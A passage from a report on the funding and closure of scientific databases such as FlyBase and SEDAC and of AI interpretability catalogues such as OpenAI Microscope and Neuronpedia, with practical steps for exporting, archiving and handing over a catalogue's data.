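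For *Sustainability during instability* (2025), Imker, whose counts of database survival appear earlier, interviewed people at nine long-lived databases that had received US federal support. Imker asked what each database was for, how it was funded and what would happen if it had to close, and checked the answers against documents. The nine included VEuPathDB, the Biodiversity Heritage Library (a digital collection of old and new literature on living things), OMIM (a catalogue of human genes and inherited disorders) and WormAtlas (images of nematode anatomy). Two took part anonymously.

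The participants expected data to become harder to obtain and reuse, and experts to leave without training successors. They also feared that research would be lost or interrupted. Staff were already spending time on fundraising instead of data, some support had been cut abruptly, and competition for the remaining grants had increased. The University of Illinois Library's *Sustaining Critical Life Science Resources* (2025) adds that many participants expected their fields to fall back on less coordinated research.

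Nine cases are enough to show how a cut can do harm, but too few to show how often it does. All nine databases had lasted for years, so the study provides little evidence about young ones, which may have fewer supporters who could help. The people interviewed want their databases to continue, and much of what they described was a prediction, so the interviews are most convincing on effects that had already happened. A follow-up in a few years could check the predictions, ideally with researchers who had to manage without one of the databases. The study appeared in October 2025, and the review platform MetaROR published it with an editorial assessment and two peer reviews in September 2026.

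Two of the nine changed institutions without closing. The Smithsonian Institution stopped hosting the administration of the Biodiversity Heritage Library after more than 20 years. The library found a fiscal sponsor, the Council on Library and Information Resources, an established nonprofit that receives and manages money on the library's behalf. The library then launched its first public fundraising campaign. WormAtlas moved from a medical college in New York to the University of Illinois, where a scientist took charge of it and the university library advised on the transfer. Both needed another organisation willing to take over, and a database that serves a small field may not find one.

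### Money from several countries

If a database draws on several countries, no single government can close it. The benefit is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose that each funder has a 5% chance of withdrawing in any year. A database with one funder then has a 5% chance of losing everything. With four equal funders that decide independently, the chance of losing all four in the same year is 0.05⁴, or about one in 160,000. But the chance of losing at least one rises to

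1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

The database would face small funding cuts more often but disastrous ones far less often. It could usually survive losing a quarter of its income if staff slowed some work while they looked for replacement funding. The chance of losing half or more of its income in a year would be about 1.4%.

Real funders are less independent than this. A recession can affect them all, and each has less reason to pay if it expects the others to cover the cost. FlyBase had teams in two countries, but that did not protect it, because nearly all its money came from one American grant.

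Progress towards joint funding has been slow. Cochrane, the Global Biodata Coalition's scientific head, writes in *Why securing the sustainability of biodata resources has never been more important* that cooperation between funders has not kept pace with the world's dependence on these databases. For 2026, the coalition planned to work towards pilot projects that would test different funding models, and to recruit more funders. These steps are useful, but FlyBase already needed money for salaries in 2025.

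The most substantial new commitment comes from the European Union. In October 2026 the European Commission announced €57 million for three databases (Allueva y Álava, 2026, *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources*). UniProt receives €30 million; GENCODE, which annotates the human and mouse genomes, €19 million; and Europe PMC, a collection of biomedical papers, €8 million. The money comes from a €65 million package for scientific databases. The Brussels Times' *EU invests €65m to bolster key biotech data amid funding vulnerabilities* (2026) cites some resources' reliance on fragmented, short-term funding as part of the background.

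This shows that public funders will pay for existing databases on a large scale, but it is weaker evidence that they will share the cost of one like FlyBase. The European Bioinformatics Institute runs all three databases, alone or with partners, and belongs to an intergovernmental laboratory with its own member states and regular budget. The European money therefore went to an organisation that Europe already supports, for databases that nearly every biologist has heard of. In the same year, the US institute restored funding for FlyBase's American teams but not its British one. Governments seem more willing to fund work in their own countries than to contribute to a common fund.

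It might be more realistic for each country to fund its own team directly, while the teams share software and a data format. Cambridge's UK grants already work this way, and they kept some curation going when the subaward ended. The disadvantage is that each team tends to specialise. Cambridge handles mutations and traits, so if its funding fails, the Indiana team may have money but nobody who can do that job.

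A single source can sometimes give a database stable funding. *AgBioData consortium recommendations for sustainable genomics and genetics databases for agriculture* compares databases funded through competitive grants, subscriptions, mixtures of grants and industry money, or a fixed line in the US government's budget. Those with a budget line, such as the maize database MaizeGDB, had the most stable support. Most of them serve valuable crops with large industries, which may be why they got the budget line. Congress can still delete the line, but for a database that qualifies, it may be worth more than several three-year grants, each of which needs its own application and reports.

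### Preparing before the grant goes

A reserve is the simplest protection, but it can rarely cover the whole payroll. FlyBase's US teams waited about ten months between the grant's cancellation and its restoration, and replacing the full grant for that period would have cost nearly $1.8 million. A database that saved the equivalent of 5% of that grant each year, about $106,000, would need almost 17 years to collect that much. It could save enough to keep two or three people for ten months, $222,000 to $333,000, in two to three years. US rules generally prevent a university from saving federal grant money for emergencies, so the reserve would have to come from fees, gifts or the institution's own funds. Kaufman's reserve helped to keep Indiana's three employees in work.

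The maintainer should keep fees in an account that does not depend on the grant. Before collecting them, the maintainer should ask the university in writing whether it will treat them as income on a particular award, and what will happen to the balance if that award ends. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a separate nonprofit can hold the money, as Phoenix does for TAIR, or a fiscal sponsor can, as one does for the Biodiversity Heritage Library. The maintainer should also set up a system for invoices and purchase orders in a normal year, when laboratories have time to add the fee to their next grant application.

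Where possible, each partner should hold its own grant instead of a subaward. This would have protected Indiana from the government's dispute with Harvard, though separate grants from the same agency could still be cut together. Separate grants also require more applications and reports, and reviewers might fund one team but reject another whose work it needs. A smaller step is to choose a second institution in advance that could take over the main grant, and to make sure someone there understands the budget and can run the website. NIH would still have to approve the transfer, which takes time, so this works best alongside a reserve.

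Finally, the maintainer needs a plan for a minimum service, with a named person for each job and a date by which it starts. The website and a complete copy of the data come first because they are cheap. FlyBase announced in December 2025 that its data were available through Amazon's open data programme (list of notices on FlyBase's website, 2026). The plan should also pay for at least one or two experienced curators to record new mutations and assign identifiers, since the stock centre and other databases need these records and identifiers. Longer summaries can wait. With such a plan, the FlyBase team could have told donors in the first week what $150,000 would buy.

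## What became of the early interpretability catalogues

The catalogues that AI researchers built between 2020 and 2024 left much less public evidence of what happened to them than FlyBase, whose troubles are documented in grant records, court rulings and appeals to donors. Companies or very small groups ran the AI catalogues, no public funder had to announce a decision about them, and their maintainers could stop work without telling anyone. Most of the surviving evidence is in launch announcements, code repositories and the release notes of other people's software.

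### OpenAI Microscope

OpenAI launched Microscope in April 2020 and presented its pictures as lasting reference material. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*, the collection held millions of images, which others could reuse under a Creative Commons licence. The networks it covered included AlexNet, which won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, and InceptionV1, which won it in 2014. The number of networks at launch is uncertain, because OpenAI's *Microscope* announcement gives both eight and nine. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) reported eight, and VentureBeat reported nine.

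Microscope's main technique was feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. The resulting image shows what can activate the neuron. Microscope also included real photographs that activated the neuron, which indicate what it responds to in practice, and charts of how some neurons responded to computer-drawn shapes.

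The networks and the software were public, so researchers could already make such pictures themselves, but it took minutes per neuron. Microscope cut this to seconds. OpenAI said that speed was essential to discovering some unexpected neurons, which respond to fine texture on one side of their field of view and smooth texture on the other.

The announcement names six contributors and says they planned to add more models and techniques within months. The last recorded addition, in March 2021, was CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. In the credits, they thank one contributor for help with the "difficult technical challenges" of moving Microscope to a different backend, so the catalogue still needed substantial engineering work a year after its launch.

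OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a notice that Microscope has closed, or a date or reason for closing it. Its announcement of the catalogue is still online and describes it in the present tense. A reader who gets an error from a neuron's address therefore has no official way to tell whether the server has a fault, the pages have moved or OpenAI has ended the service, or to find out where the images went.

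### The Circuits articles

Much of the same OpenAI team wrote the Circuits articles, a series in the online journal Distill that tried to explain InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. These articles would be among the first affected if Microscope's pages stopped working, because they make claims about individual neurons and cite them by number.

The first article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), gives the same example of a car detector built from wheel and window detectors. It was published in March 2020, a month before Microscope opened, and its links for those neurons go to a separate "weight explorer" on Google's cloud storage. These links could outlast Microscope if somebody keeps the storage account open. The explorer is also more useful than Microscope for this claim, because it shows the connections between neurons.

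*Zoom In* lists seven ways to test whether a neuron detects curves. Microscope supplied the artificial pictures and real photographs used in two of them. Two more use the network's weights to see how earlier neurons produce the response and how later ones use it. For the other three, a researcher draws artificial curves, rotates photographs that activate the neuron, or builds a copy of the circuit by hand. Losing Microscope would slow the first two tests, which are the quickest, but a researcher could still do all seven as long as the weights survive.

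Some of the evidence, such as labels assigned by hand, would be harder to replace. For a study of neuron 379 in layer 3b in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly each image activated the neuron. The neuron fired in only 11% of cases, and curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total output. *Curve Detectors* argues that many of the remaining activations came from subtle curves that he had missed. Anyone with the network can measure the activations again, but another person would sort some of the images differently, so a researcher needs the original labels to check the original result exactly.

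Distill has been on an indefinite break since July 2021, and its editors gave burnout as one of the reasons. Its articles remain useful, and their licence lets anyone copy the text and diagrams. A Princeton University website, for example, has a printable copy of *Zoom In* that includes the addresses of its links.

Distill also holds an older set of InceptionV1 pictures in the appendix to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), where readers can browse the network's units from layer 3a to layer 5b. These pictures predate Microscope by three years, so they can partly replace its images but are not copies of them.

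### Lucid, the software behind the pictures

The decline of Lucid, the open-source library that generated Microscope's visualisations, is much better documented than Microscope's own. Lucid depended on TensorFlow 1, the first version of Google's software for building neural networks. After Colab, Google's free notebook service, made TensorFlow 2 the default, users could still run Lucid by adding one line that selected the old version, as Lucid's README recommended. The README also warned that the library was research code, maintained by volunteers who could offer little technical support.

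The workaround stopped working in August 2022, when Google's *Release notes* for Colab listed "Removed support for TensorFlow 1". In December Colab upgraded to Python 3.8, which TensorFlow 1 had never supported, so users could no longer get round the problem by installing TensorFlow 1 themselves. Several Circuits articles link to Colab notebooks that reproduce their results, and any notebook that still requires TensorFlow 1 will now fail unless somebody rewrites it.

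Lucid's maintainers made their last change on 6 February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a website that tracks open-source software. They later archived the repository with 85 issues still open, which left the code readable but closed to changes. Many people were interested in Lucid (more than 4,600 had marked it as a favourite and 656 had made their own copies), but using a library takes far less time than moving it to a new version of TensorFlow.

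A volunteer who adapted Lucid in August 2022 would have had to keep maintaining it. Over the next eight months, Colab upgraded TensorFlow three times, Python twice and its operating system once. Most such upgrades don't break a given program, but someone has to check each one. The pictures Lucid had already made were unaffected, since an image file doesn't need TensorFlow. Lucid's failure can explain why outsiders found it harder to check or extend Microscope, but it would not by itself take the website offline.

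### Ports and rebuilds

Volunteers had already begun to replace Lucid before it stopped working. At least one modified copy runs on TensorFlow 2. The better-known replacement is Lucent, which adapts Lucid to PyTorch, the software most AI researchers now use. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Lucent*, the project dates from May 2020, less than a month after Microscope's launch, and was last changed in March 2025. Lucent's developers have no connection with Lucid or OpenAI and still describe their work as "pre-alpha", meaning early and unfinished.

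*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) nevertheless used Lucent, with small changes to its version of the network, to apply sparse autoencoders to the layers that the Circuits articles had covered. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed gaps in the angles to which the curve neurons of layer 3b responded, and the 2024 study found features that detect curves at some of the missing angles. A catalogue of single neurons has no entry for such features, because each one is a pattern across several neurons. Reviving Microscope would restore the neuron entries, but comparing them with these features would also require a feature catalogue.

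A port doesn't necessarily preserve the meaning of a neuron's number. Lucent's tutorial loads a copy of InceptionV1 from PyTorch's own collection, while its README loads one supplied with Lucent. Several versions of the network exist, and the same neuron can respond to different things in two networks that have the same design but were trained differently. A reader has to confirm that the weights are the ones OpenAI studied before looking up the car detector at number 447. If they aren't, the program will still produce a picture, and the reader won't be able to tell from it that it came from a different network.

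Two people have also rebuilt the browser itself, though neither website gives a date. *conv2d0 · Channel 0* is a page from an "Inception V1 microscope" hosted on Hugging Face. For each neuron, the microscope shows one artificial picture and the ten photographs that activate it most strongly, with a crop showing which part of each photograph mattered. The underlying dataset is available separately, which would make it easier for someone else to take over the site. Shin's *Feature Visualization* is an interactive playground for more than 1,500 units, perhaps 15% of InceptionV1's about 10,000 neurons.

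The rebuilt pages make it quick to look up a neuron again, but they cover only InceptionV1, not Microscope's other networks. Their artificial pictures won't be identical to Microscope's, because each picture depends on the random starting image and on many settings. A similar picture is good enough for most purposes, but OpenAI intended researchers in different places, years apart, to look at the same image. Researchers can't use a new image to settle a disagreement about what somebody saw in the old one. Links in older papers won't lead to the new sites unless OpenAI redirects them.

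Showing only the strongest examples can also mislead readers. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 379 contain clocks, so someone who sees only the top ten could reasonably call it a clock detector. To avoid this mistake, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* divided each feature's range of activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images from each. A single artificial picture has a similar weakness. Neuron 55 in layer 4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and one picture may not show all three.

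The cost of computing is unlikely to hold such projects back, since the earlier estimate for image networks was only $1,500. A complete replacement would also need someone to find the right weights, choose sensible settings, check the neuron numbers and maintain the website. The people who rebuild browsers mostly do so in their spare time.

### Catalogues of language models

As interest moved from image networks to language models, new catalogues showed passages of text instead of pictures. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, built Neuroscope in 2022. It shows the passages that most strongly activate each neuron in a range of language models, including GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Nanda described it as a companion to his research and did not promise a permanent service. Neuroscope is best described as frozen because nobody has extended it to newer models, which Gerstner and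 Schütze complained about.

In 2023 Albert Garde, Esben Kran and Fazl Barez released DeepDecipher, which showed Neuroscope's passages beside diagrams of the word patterns that activate a neuron and let other programs request the data directly. If Neuroscope's website failed, DeepDecipher could still hold some of its records, though a small research group ran DeepDecipher too. Copying entries to a second website protects them against loss, but it also copies any errors they contain.

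No one appears to have announced the closure of Neuroscope or DeepDecipher. The models they cover are public, so anyone can run GPT-2 on a collection of text and record which passages activate a neuron. The resulting list will match Neuroscope's only if the text is the same, but it will be good enough to test most claims about what a neuron does.

In May 2023 Bills and colleagues released OpenAI's next catalogue, with GPT-4's explanation of every neuron in GPT-2, a score for each explanation, and a viewer to browse them. They called the explanations imperfect. The largest version of GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons, about 30 times as many as InceptionV1 and too many to examine by hand. OpenAI put the paper, viewer and data on rented cloud storage, and the paper was still there in June 2026. This suggests that the data is still there too, but it doesn't show that the viewer works, because the viewer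 has to fetch a separate record for each neuron.

The code released with the explanations caused trouble much sooner. Within months, a researcher trying to work out how OpenAI had obtained its activation records complained that the demonstration notebooks did not run and that questions on the repository had gone unanswered since May. This was only one user's experience, and the problem may have been on the user's side, but that user already found the catalogue hard to verify even though every entry was online.

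Some of OpenAI's data did pass into a later catalogue. In 2024 the company released sparse autoencoders for the smallest version of GPT-2, and Neuronpedia now lists their features. One set, from a single part of the model's fourth layer, has 32,768 features. For example, to build the entry for feature 3,661, Neuronpedia took the autoencoder's weights, ran the model on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each (tokens are words or pieces of words) and collected the strongest activations. A small OpenAI model then labelled the feature as responding to web links for uploaded content. A new maintainer could therefore produce fresh examples and labels from about three million tokens of public text, without copying OpenAI's website.

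OpenAI has continued to work this way. It collaborated with Neuronpedia on a public viewer for a more recent experimental model trained on Python code.

### When the model is withdrawn

Neuronpedia could do this because OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights. The maker of a closed model keeps its weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through the company's service. Two of the largest feature catalogues of 2024 describe closed models. In May, Anthropic published a browser for features of its chatbot Claude 3 Sonnet, from a study that had extracted millions of them. A few weeks later, OpenAI published 16 million features from GPT-4.

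Outsiders could not fully check these entries even while the models were in service. A customer could send text to Claude 3 Sonnet and read its reply but could not see which features had been active, because that requires the weights of both the model and the autoencoder. Readers can still judge whether the displayed passages fit a feature's label, but they can't run new passages to look for exceptions. Testing new passages exposed the mislabelled French feature on Neuronpedia, described earlier.

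Anthropic briefly let the public try one feature through Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had artificially strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When Willison asked the model for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". He reported that it seemed to be unavailable about 24 hours after its release. The demonstration was good evidence that strengthening the feature made the model bring up the bridge. It didn't test the other half of the claim in the browser, that the feature is normally active when the bridge comes up and inactive when it doesn't.

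Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, so outsiders can no longer even compare the listed features with the model's ordinary behaviour. The browser's contents are as accurate as they were, because the model they describe has not changed, but readers now have to take them on trust. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its staff could therefore rerun the study, and it could in principle let an outside auditor do so. This is much better than deleting the weights, but it depends on the company surviving and keeping its policy.

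AI companies have reasons to keep weights private, including competition and the risk of misuse, so requiring them to release weights along with features would probably mean fewer published features. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by publishing autoencoders for GPT-2 along with its GPT-4 results. Outsiders can check that the method works on a small public model, which gives them some reason to believe the GPT-4 results. But this doesn't confirm any particular GPT-4 feature, and the method may work less well on a far larger model.

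The survival of a catalogue of a closed model therefore also depends on whether the model's owner would choose to rebuild it. If Anthropic's browser disappeared and nobody had saved a copy, only Anthropic could replace it, whereas a researcher with a graphics processor could remake Neuroscope.

### The closure of Papers with Code

The closure of Papers with Code is better documented, though the site was not an interpretability catalogue. It linked machine-learning papers to their software and kept tables of the best results on thousands of tests. Meta had run it since 2019 and closed it with little warning in July 2025, redirecting visitors to a page on GitHub. Hugging Face then worked with Meta to open a successor that lists popular new papers.

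The successor did not at first continue the tables of results, which were the main reason many researchers had visited Papers with Code. However, the site had regularly published complete exports under an open licence, so the tables survived as files that other people could put back online without Meta's help. The volunteers who had added new results were harder to replace, and without new results such tables become outdated within months.

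Microscope's images also had an open licence, but this only gave people permission to copy them. OpenAI encouraged researchers to reuse the images without mentioning a bulk download, and few people would save millions of pictures one page at a time. Papers with Code had a complete export, although preserving its contents mattered less, because results tables go out of date much faster than images of InceptionV1, a model that will never change.

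### Known and possible causes

The technical cause of Lucid's end is clear, since Colab dropped the software that the library needed and its volunteers did not adapt it. The records don't include the volunteers' reasons for not adapting it or for archiving the repository when they did. Distill's editors explained why they stopped. No comparable statement exists for Microscope, so even a plausible explanation of what happened to it is a guess.

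Staff departures are one possible explanation. Chris Olah, who led much of the work on InceptionV1, left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and helped to found Anthropic. But two of Microscope's six contributors, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, were still at OpenAI in May 2023, when they co-wrote its GPT-2 neuron paper. That was more than two years after the catalogue's last recorded addition. They may have had no time to maintain it, or no instruction to do so.

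OpenAI's interpretability publications moved from image networks to GPT-2 neurons in 2023 and then to GPT-4 features in 2024. This suggests that its research interests changed, which would explain why Microscope stopped growing. It doesn't explain as well why OpenAI would take a finished website offline, because storing and serving old pictures costs little and doesn't require anyone to study them.

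Old software is the third possible cause. The credits in the CLIP article show that Microscope's backend had caused difficulties by early 2021. A security flaw or an expired account can take down a website that nobody wants to close, and the people left at the company may not know how to repair it. That could have happened to Microscope, but there is no evidence that it did.

These explanations could be true together, since a team that has changed subject and lost members has less reason to fix an old website. Telling them apart would require OpenAI's internal records or an account from the people involved. A two-sentence note on the announcement page, giving a date and a reason, would have settled the question.

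## Designing a catalogue that can be moved, closed or rebuilt

A closure notice is of little use unless it can direct readers to a copy of the data. When a catalogue's money runs out, its maintainer may have only a few weeks to arrange one, and the people who know how the catalogue works may already be looking for other jobs. Most of the preparation takes less work at launch, and some of it is possible only then.

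The NASA Socioeconomic Data and Applications Center (SEDAC), a collection of population, poverty and environmental data at Columbia University, prepared better than most and still had a difficult closure. Its last manager, de Sherbinin, recounts in *Things Fall Apart* (2026) that NASA ordered it to stop work on 7 March 2025. By early April its 300 datasets had disappeared from NASA's catalogue, although SEDAC's own servers were still running. Users were asking why its permanent identifiers no longer worked. Most of the data are available again, thanks to months of work by people who were losing their jobs.

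### How repositories have closed

Many closures leave much less behind. Strecker and colleagues drew their sample from re3data, a registry that listed 3,069 research data repositories in January 2023, 223 of them with a recorded end date. They removed seven duplicates and 25 repositories that did not meet their definition of closure, which left the 191 closures mentioned earlier. They then looked for the reasons for closure and any trace of the data in the repositories' websites, archived copies of those websites and published descriptions.

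The team found both start and end dates for 158 repositories, which had run for between one and 57 years, with a median of 12. These figures leave out the 94% of listed repositories that were still open, so they don't estimate how long a new repository will last. They do suggest that the people who close a repository will often not be the ones who started it. Short-lived repositories were more often institutional (23.7%) than long-lived ones (7.5%).

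Most of the known causes of closure were decisions, such as funding cuts and reorganisations, so somebody could usually have given notice. But fewer than half of the repositories named a successor for their data. The ones that did used 75 different successors, most of which took in only one collection.

Gibson and Thaney (2026) add that more than half of the nearly 200 closures recorded over 25 years have happened since 2018. This is weak evidence that closures are speeding up, because re3data opened only in 2012 and probably missed many earlier closures. Strecker and colleagues found fairly steady growth from 2012 on.

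### Five steps at launch

The maintainer should start by storing the entries separately from the website, in documented files in a common format that the website reads. The entries then remain usable when the website's software no longer runs. SEDAC gave up expensive server licences and switched off hardware, then found that its remaining systems depended on them and that it could no longer reach many of its internal input data. It had moved too slowly to copy the data, even onto portable drives. Separating the data might take an engineer a few days when a catalogue is new, but could take months if done years later.

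The next step is a regular export under an open licence. The export preserves a copy if the maintainer disappears, and the licence lets someone else publish it. De Sherbinin believes that rescuing SEDAC's data would have been impossible if Columbia had not kept the copyright. A catalogue that collects labels or comments from visitors should have them accept the licence when they submit, because nobody will be able to trace thousands of contributors later.

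Neuronpedia already publishes exports. Lin reported in March 2025 that they covered 11 models, with more than 50 million explanations and three billion activations, and that people could load them into a copy of Neuronpedia on their own machines. Few people have room for terabytes, so it would help to publish the labels and identifiers as a separate file. Assuming 100 bytes each, 50 million explanations would take up 5 gigabytes, about a thousandth of the full collection. Producing the file takes almost no work once it is automated.

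Persistent identifiers keep citations working when the website moves. A common kind is the DOI (digital object identifier), which Zenodo, a research archive at CERN, issues free with each deposit. A catalogue with 50 million features can give a DOI to each release rather than to each feature, and identify an entry within the release by model, layer, autoencoder version and number. For links to individual entries, a redirect service such as PURL, which the Internet Archive runs, can forward many addresses with one rule.

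The main drawback is having to keep track of who can change the redirects. After SEDAC closed, NASA asked it to hand over control of its DOIs, and the copies that SEDAC had placed in another archive needed new DOIs. The same dataset can therefore have two permanent identifiers, which de Sherbinin considers a minor inconvenience for keeping the data available.

For a computed catalogue, the maintainer also has to record how each entry came about. The record should cover:

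- the exact model version, with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes)
- the model weights, and those of any sparse autoencoder
- the input texts or pictures, and how the program cropped, scaled or divided them
- the code, the versions of its libraries, and every setting, including random starting values
- for machine-written labels, the prompt and the version of the model that wrote them

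This record helps maintainers avoid rebuilding an entry from the wrong network. Producing it takes perhaps a day's work, since a program can write most of it while generating the entries, but a forgotten setting may be impossible to recover five years later. It also helps to save ten sample inputs with their correct activations, so that anyone who loads the model can check within minutes that it is the right one. If a licence forbids copying the weights or pictures, the maintainer can still publish their checksums and say where to get the originals.

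Finally, the maintainer should deposit copies with an archive that has a different owner and budget. Third Bit's *Preserving Your Work*, from a workshop on closing software projects, suggests Zenodo or Software Heritage, an archive of source code. It advises caution with institutional repositories, because the maintainer may lose access to them or they may close too. Neuronpedia keeps 35 models, including sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, on Hugging Face and its exports in its own cloud storage. This protects the files against a failed disk, but they still depend on accounts that Neuronpedia has to keep open.

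Zenodo is free to use, but it has usually limited each record to 50 gigabytes. The file of labels would fit easily in one record, while the full five terabytes would need about 100 records or a special arrangement. A second copy on rented storage would cost about $1,500 a year at the price assumed earlier.

Some biological databases go much further. Sharma, Munteanu and colleagues (2025), in *A decentralized future for the open-science databases*, describe how centres in the United States, Europe and Japan exchange DNA sequences every day, so that each can serve them if another fails. But more than 20 of the American centre's other resources are only partly shared, because synchronising so much data is difficult. A catalogue of a fixed model changes much less, so a new deposit after each release would be enough.

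### Can an outsider restore it?

The best test of these preparations is whether someone outside the team can restore the catalogue from public files alone. The maintainer gives a competent outsider only the DOI of the latest deposit. The outsider works without passwords or help from the team, on a new machine that cannot reach the catalogue's servers. They check that the files are complete, start the website or a simple search page, and compare the restored entries with the live ones. They then recompute a few entries from the model weights. Every question they have to ask shows a gap in the documentation.

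A program should compare every entry if it can. If people have to check by hand, a sample of 50 will miss a fault that affects 5% of entries only about 8% of the time:

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

A check of this sample has about a 61% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of entries, so a clean result does not rule out rare damage. Three days of work would cost about $1,800 at FlyBase's average cost per person, assuming 220 working days a year.

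According to eve.gd's *What's the point of having open scholarly infrastructures* (2023), the ideal behind openness is that a service should persist and others should be able to fork it (copy it and run it independently). Neuronpedia is well on the way to this, since its code and public data are available. Lin wrote that the team had tested its set-up instructions, although some details were unfinished. An outsider's attempt would be better evidence, because people who built a system can fill gaps in the instructions without noticing.

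Coding agents are also making the website easier to rebuild, although they can't recover labels that nobody exported. Lin reported that one agent, Claude Code, had built a new application from Neuronpedia's components after a single prompt, with no corrections. Such agents have improved greatly since then, and a maintainer could have one repeat the restoration after every release.

SEDAC's experience shows why the test should include the data's destination. Under an agreement made in 2022, Columbia's libraries were to host SEDAC's data if its NASA contract ended. When the contract ended, the library platform's file-size limit would have split the collection in two, so the team looked elsewhere. A trial upload in 2022 of the largest files would have revealed the problem in time to solve it.

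### A plan for closure and the money to carry it out

The Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure (POSI), one of two widely used standards that cover planning for closure, are commitments that organisations adopt voluntarily. Under the current version, POSI (2025), an organisation should have a "living will", a public account of how it would transfer its data, services and staff to a successor or wind them down. It should also set criteria for an acceptable successor, reduce its dependence on a few individuals, and deposit its content, data and software with at least one trusted outside archive.

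The original version, POSI (2015), set a goal of saving enough for 12 months of operations. The current version leaves the amount to each organisation's governing body, which should base it on the likely cost of a transfer or an orderly closure. The current approach is more realistic for a small catalogue. By the earlier estimates, running Neuronpedia for a full year would cost at least $215,000, while three months of its founder and contractors would cost $46,500 to $52,500. Three months should be enough to make a final export and set up redirects if the exports already work, but probably not to find a new maintainer.

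Few catalogues could follow every principle. One principle is that time-limited grants should pay only for time-limited work, which would have ruled out the grant that paid FlyBase's curators. Another is that revenue should come from services, not data, which would rule out TAIR's paywall, although the paywall has kept TAIR running. The principles on deposits and closure plans are much easier to adopt because they cost little and don't require finding a different funder.

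CoreTrustSeal, a nonprofit that certifies data repositories, requires them to have a plan for preserving their data and metadata and keeping both accessible (requirement R03, continuity of service; CoreTrustSeal, 2022). *Conversational CoreTrustSeal*, an unofficial guide, explains that applicants must show they have considered the worst case, but don't need a blueprint for replacing every expert service.

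Certification shows that a repository has a plan but doesn't show that the plan will work. BIIACS had a certificate from CoreTrustSeal's predecessor, and its data still disappeared. SEDAC had a CoreTrustSeal certificate, but the rescue eventually used an archive that SEDAC's plan had not named. SEDAC had also kept a complete offline archive on discs, which it could have used if everything else had failed. These two cases cannot show whether certified repositories lose less data on average.

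Small repositories often find R03 hard to meet, as CoreTrustSeal (2026) acknowledged when it endorsed a free template for closure plans. Three German institutions that look after educational research data worked on the template for two and a half years (Recker, Pegelow and colleagues, 2026, *Hope for the Best, Plan for the Worst*). The closing repository and a possible successor each fill it in, then compare their answers on content, legal terms and technology. The questions include which datasets must move in any case, which services users cannot do without, and whether agreements with contributors allow a transfer.

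Recker and colleagues recommend starting the plan when a repository opens and updating it about every three years. They designed the template around social science data, some of it about identifiable people. A plan for a catalogue of neurons can therefore skip many of the legal questions, but it needs additional questions about model weights and computing.

### Closing in order

Third Bit's *Governance, Assets, and State* recommends writing down in advance who can decide to close a catalogue and under what conditions. It cites the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source projects and treats three active participants as the minimum for a viable one. A catalogue's maintainers could set their own trigger, such as having less than a year's money left or only one person with the passwords. Without a trigger, a maintainer hoping for one more grant may wait until there is no money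 left to close the catalogue properly.

The public notice should come next, giving the last day for new entries, the last day of the website and where the data is intended to go. A year's notice is a sensible aim. SEDAC began working with its new host in late April 2025 and opened the new collection on 18 September, but its largest and oldest datasets had not yet been moved when de Sherbinin wrote about the process in early 2026. The whole collection was only about six terabytes, close to the size of Neuronpedia's. Funders do not always allow a year. Recker and colleagues cite Britain's Arts and Humanities Data Service, which lost all its funding with less than 12 months' warning.

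The maintainer then stops all editing before making the final export, so that nothing changes after the copy is made. The export needs its own DOI and a short description of what worked, what was broken and what remained unfinished. For an interpretability catalogue, it should also include rejected labels and the history of corrections, because later researchers may want to know why, for example, a neuron was no longer labelled a clock detector.

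A deposit keeps the files available, while a handover also gives users someone to ask about them. If another organisation is willing to take over, the maintainer should check that it has staff for the job. SEDAC considered Zenodo, but uploading there required programming that its depleted team could not do. A subscription archive charged yearly fees that SEDAC could not be sure of paying. SEDAC chose the Harvard Dataverse, a general archive for research data, where a separate project had staff who could load the files. The archive also had its own endowment and a mirror in Canada, which mattered because Harvard's federal funding was itself suspended. De Sherbinin warns that a general archive can't replace specialists who know the strengths and weaknesses of each dataset.

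Redirects should send each old address to the matching new entry, not to the new site's front page, where readers would have to search again. The maintainer also has to keep paying for the domain name, which would cost $200 over ten years at an assumed $20 a year. In *Bioinformatics Tools And Resources Obituary Section*, a discussion on the forum Biostars, a contributor named Mary reported that the address of BioHealthBase, a database on dangerous pathogens, had become a page of advertisements. She contacted the database paper's author but got no reply.

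The last step is to leave a page at the old address with the closing date, the reason, the DOI of the final export and the new location. When a US government centre dropped GENSAT, an atlas of gene activity in the nervous system, it cited budget constraints in its notice and linked to the project's own database. Strecker and colleagues found that most closed repositories left no such page. A maintainer can write one in an hour, and it should be a plain file that needs no database or software updates. Leaving data on an FTP server is less reliable, because browsers have been dropping support for FTP, an old transfer method that some closed repositories relied on.

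### Rescue after an unplanned closure

If a catalogue disappears without warning, the quickest place to look is a web archive. The Internet Archive and similar services follow links and store what the server sends back, which works well for articles and notices. Strecker and colleagues relied partly on archived pages to find out what had happened to repositories.

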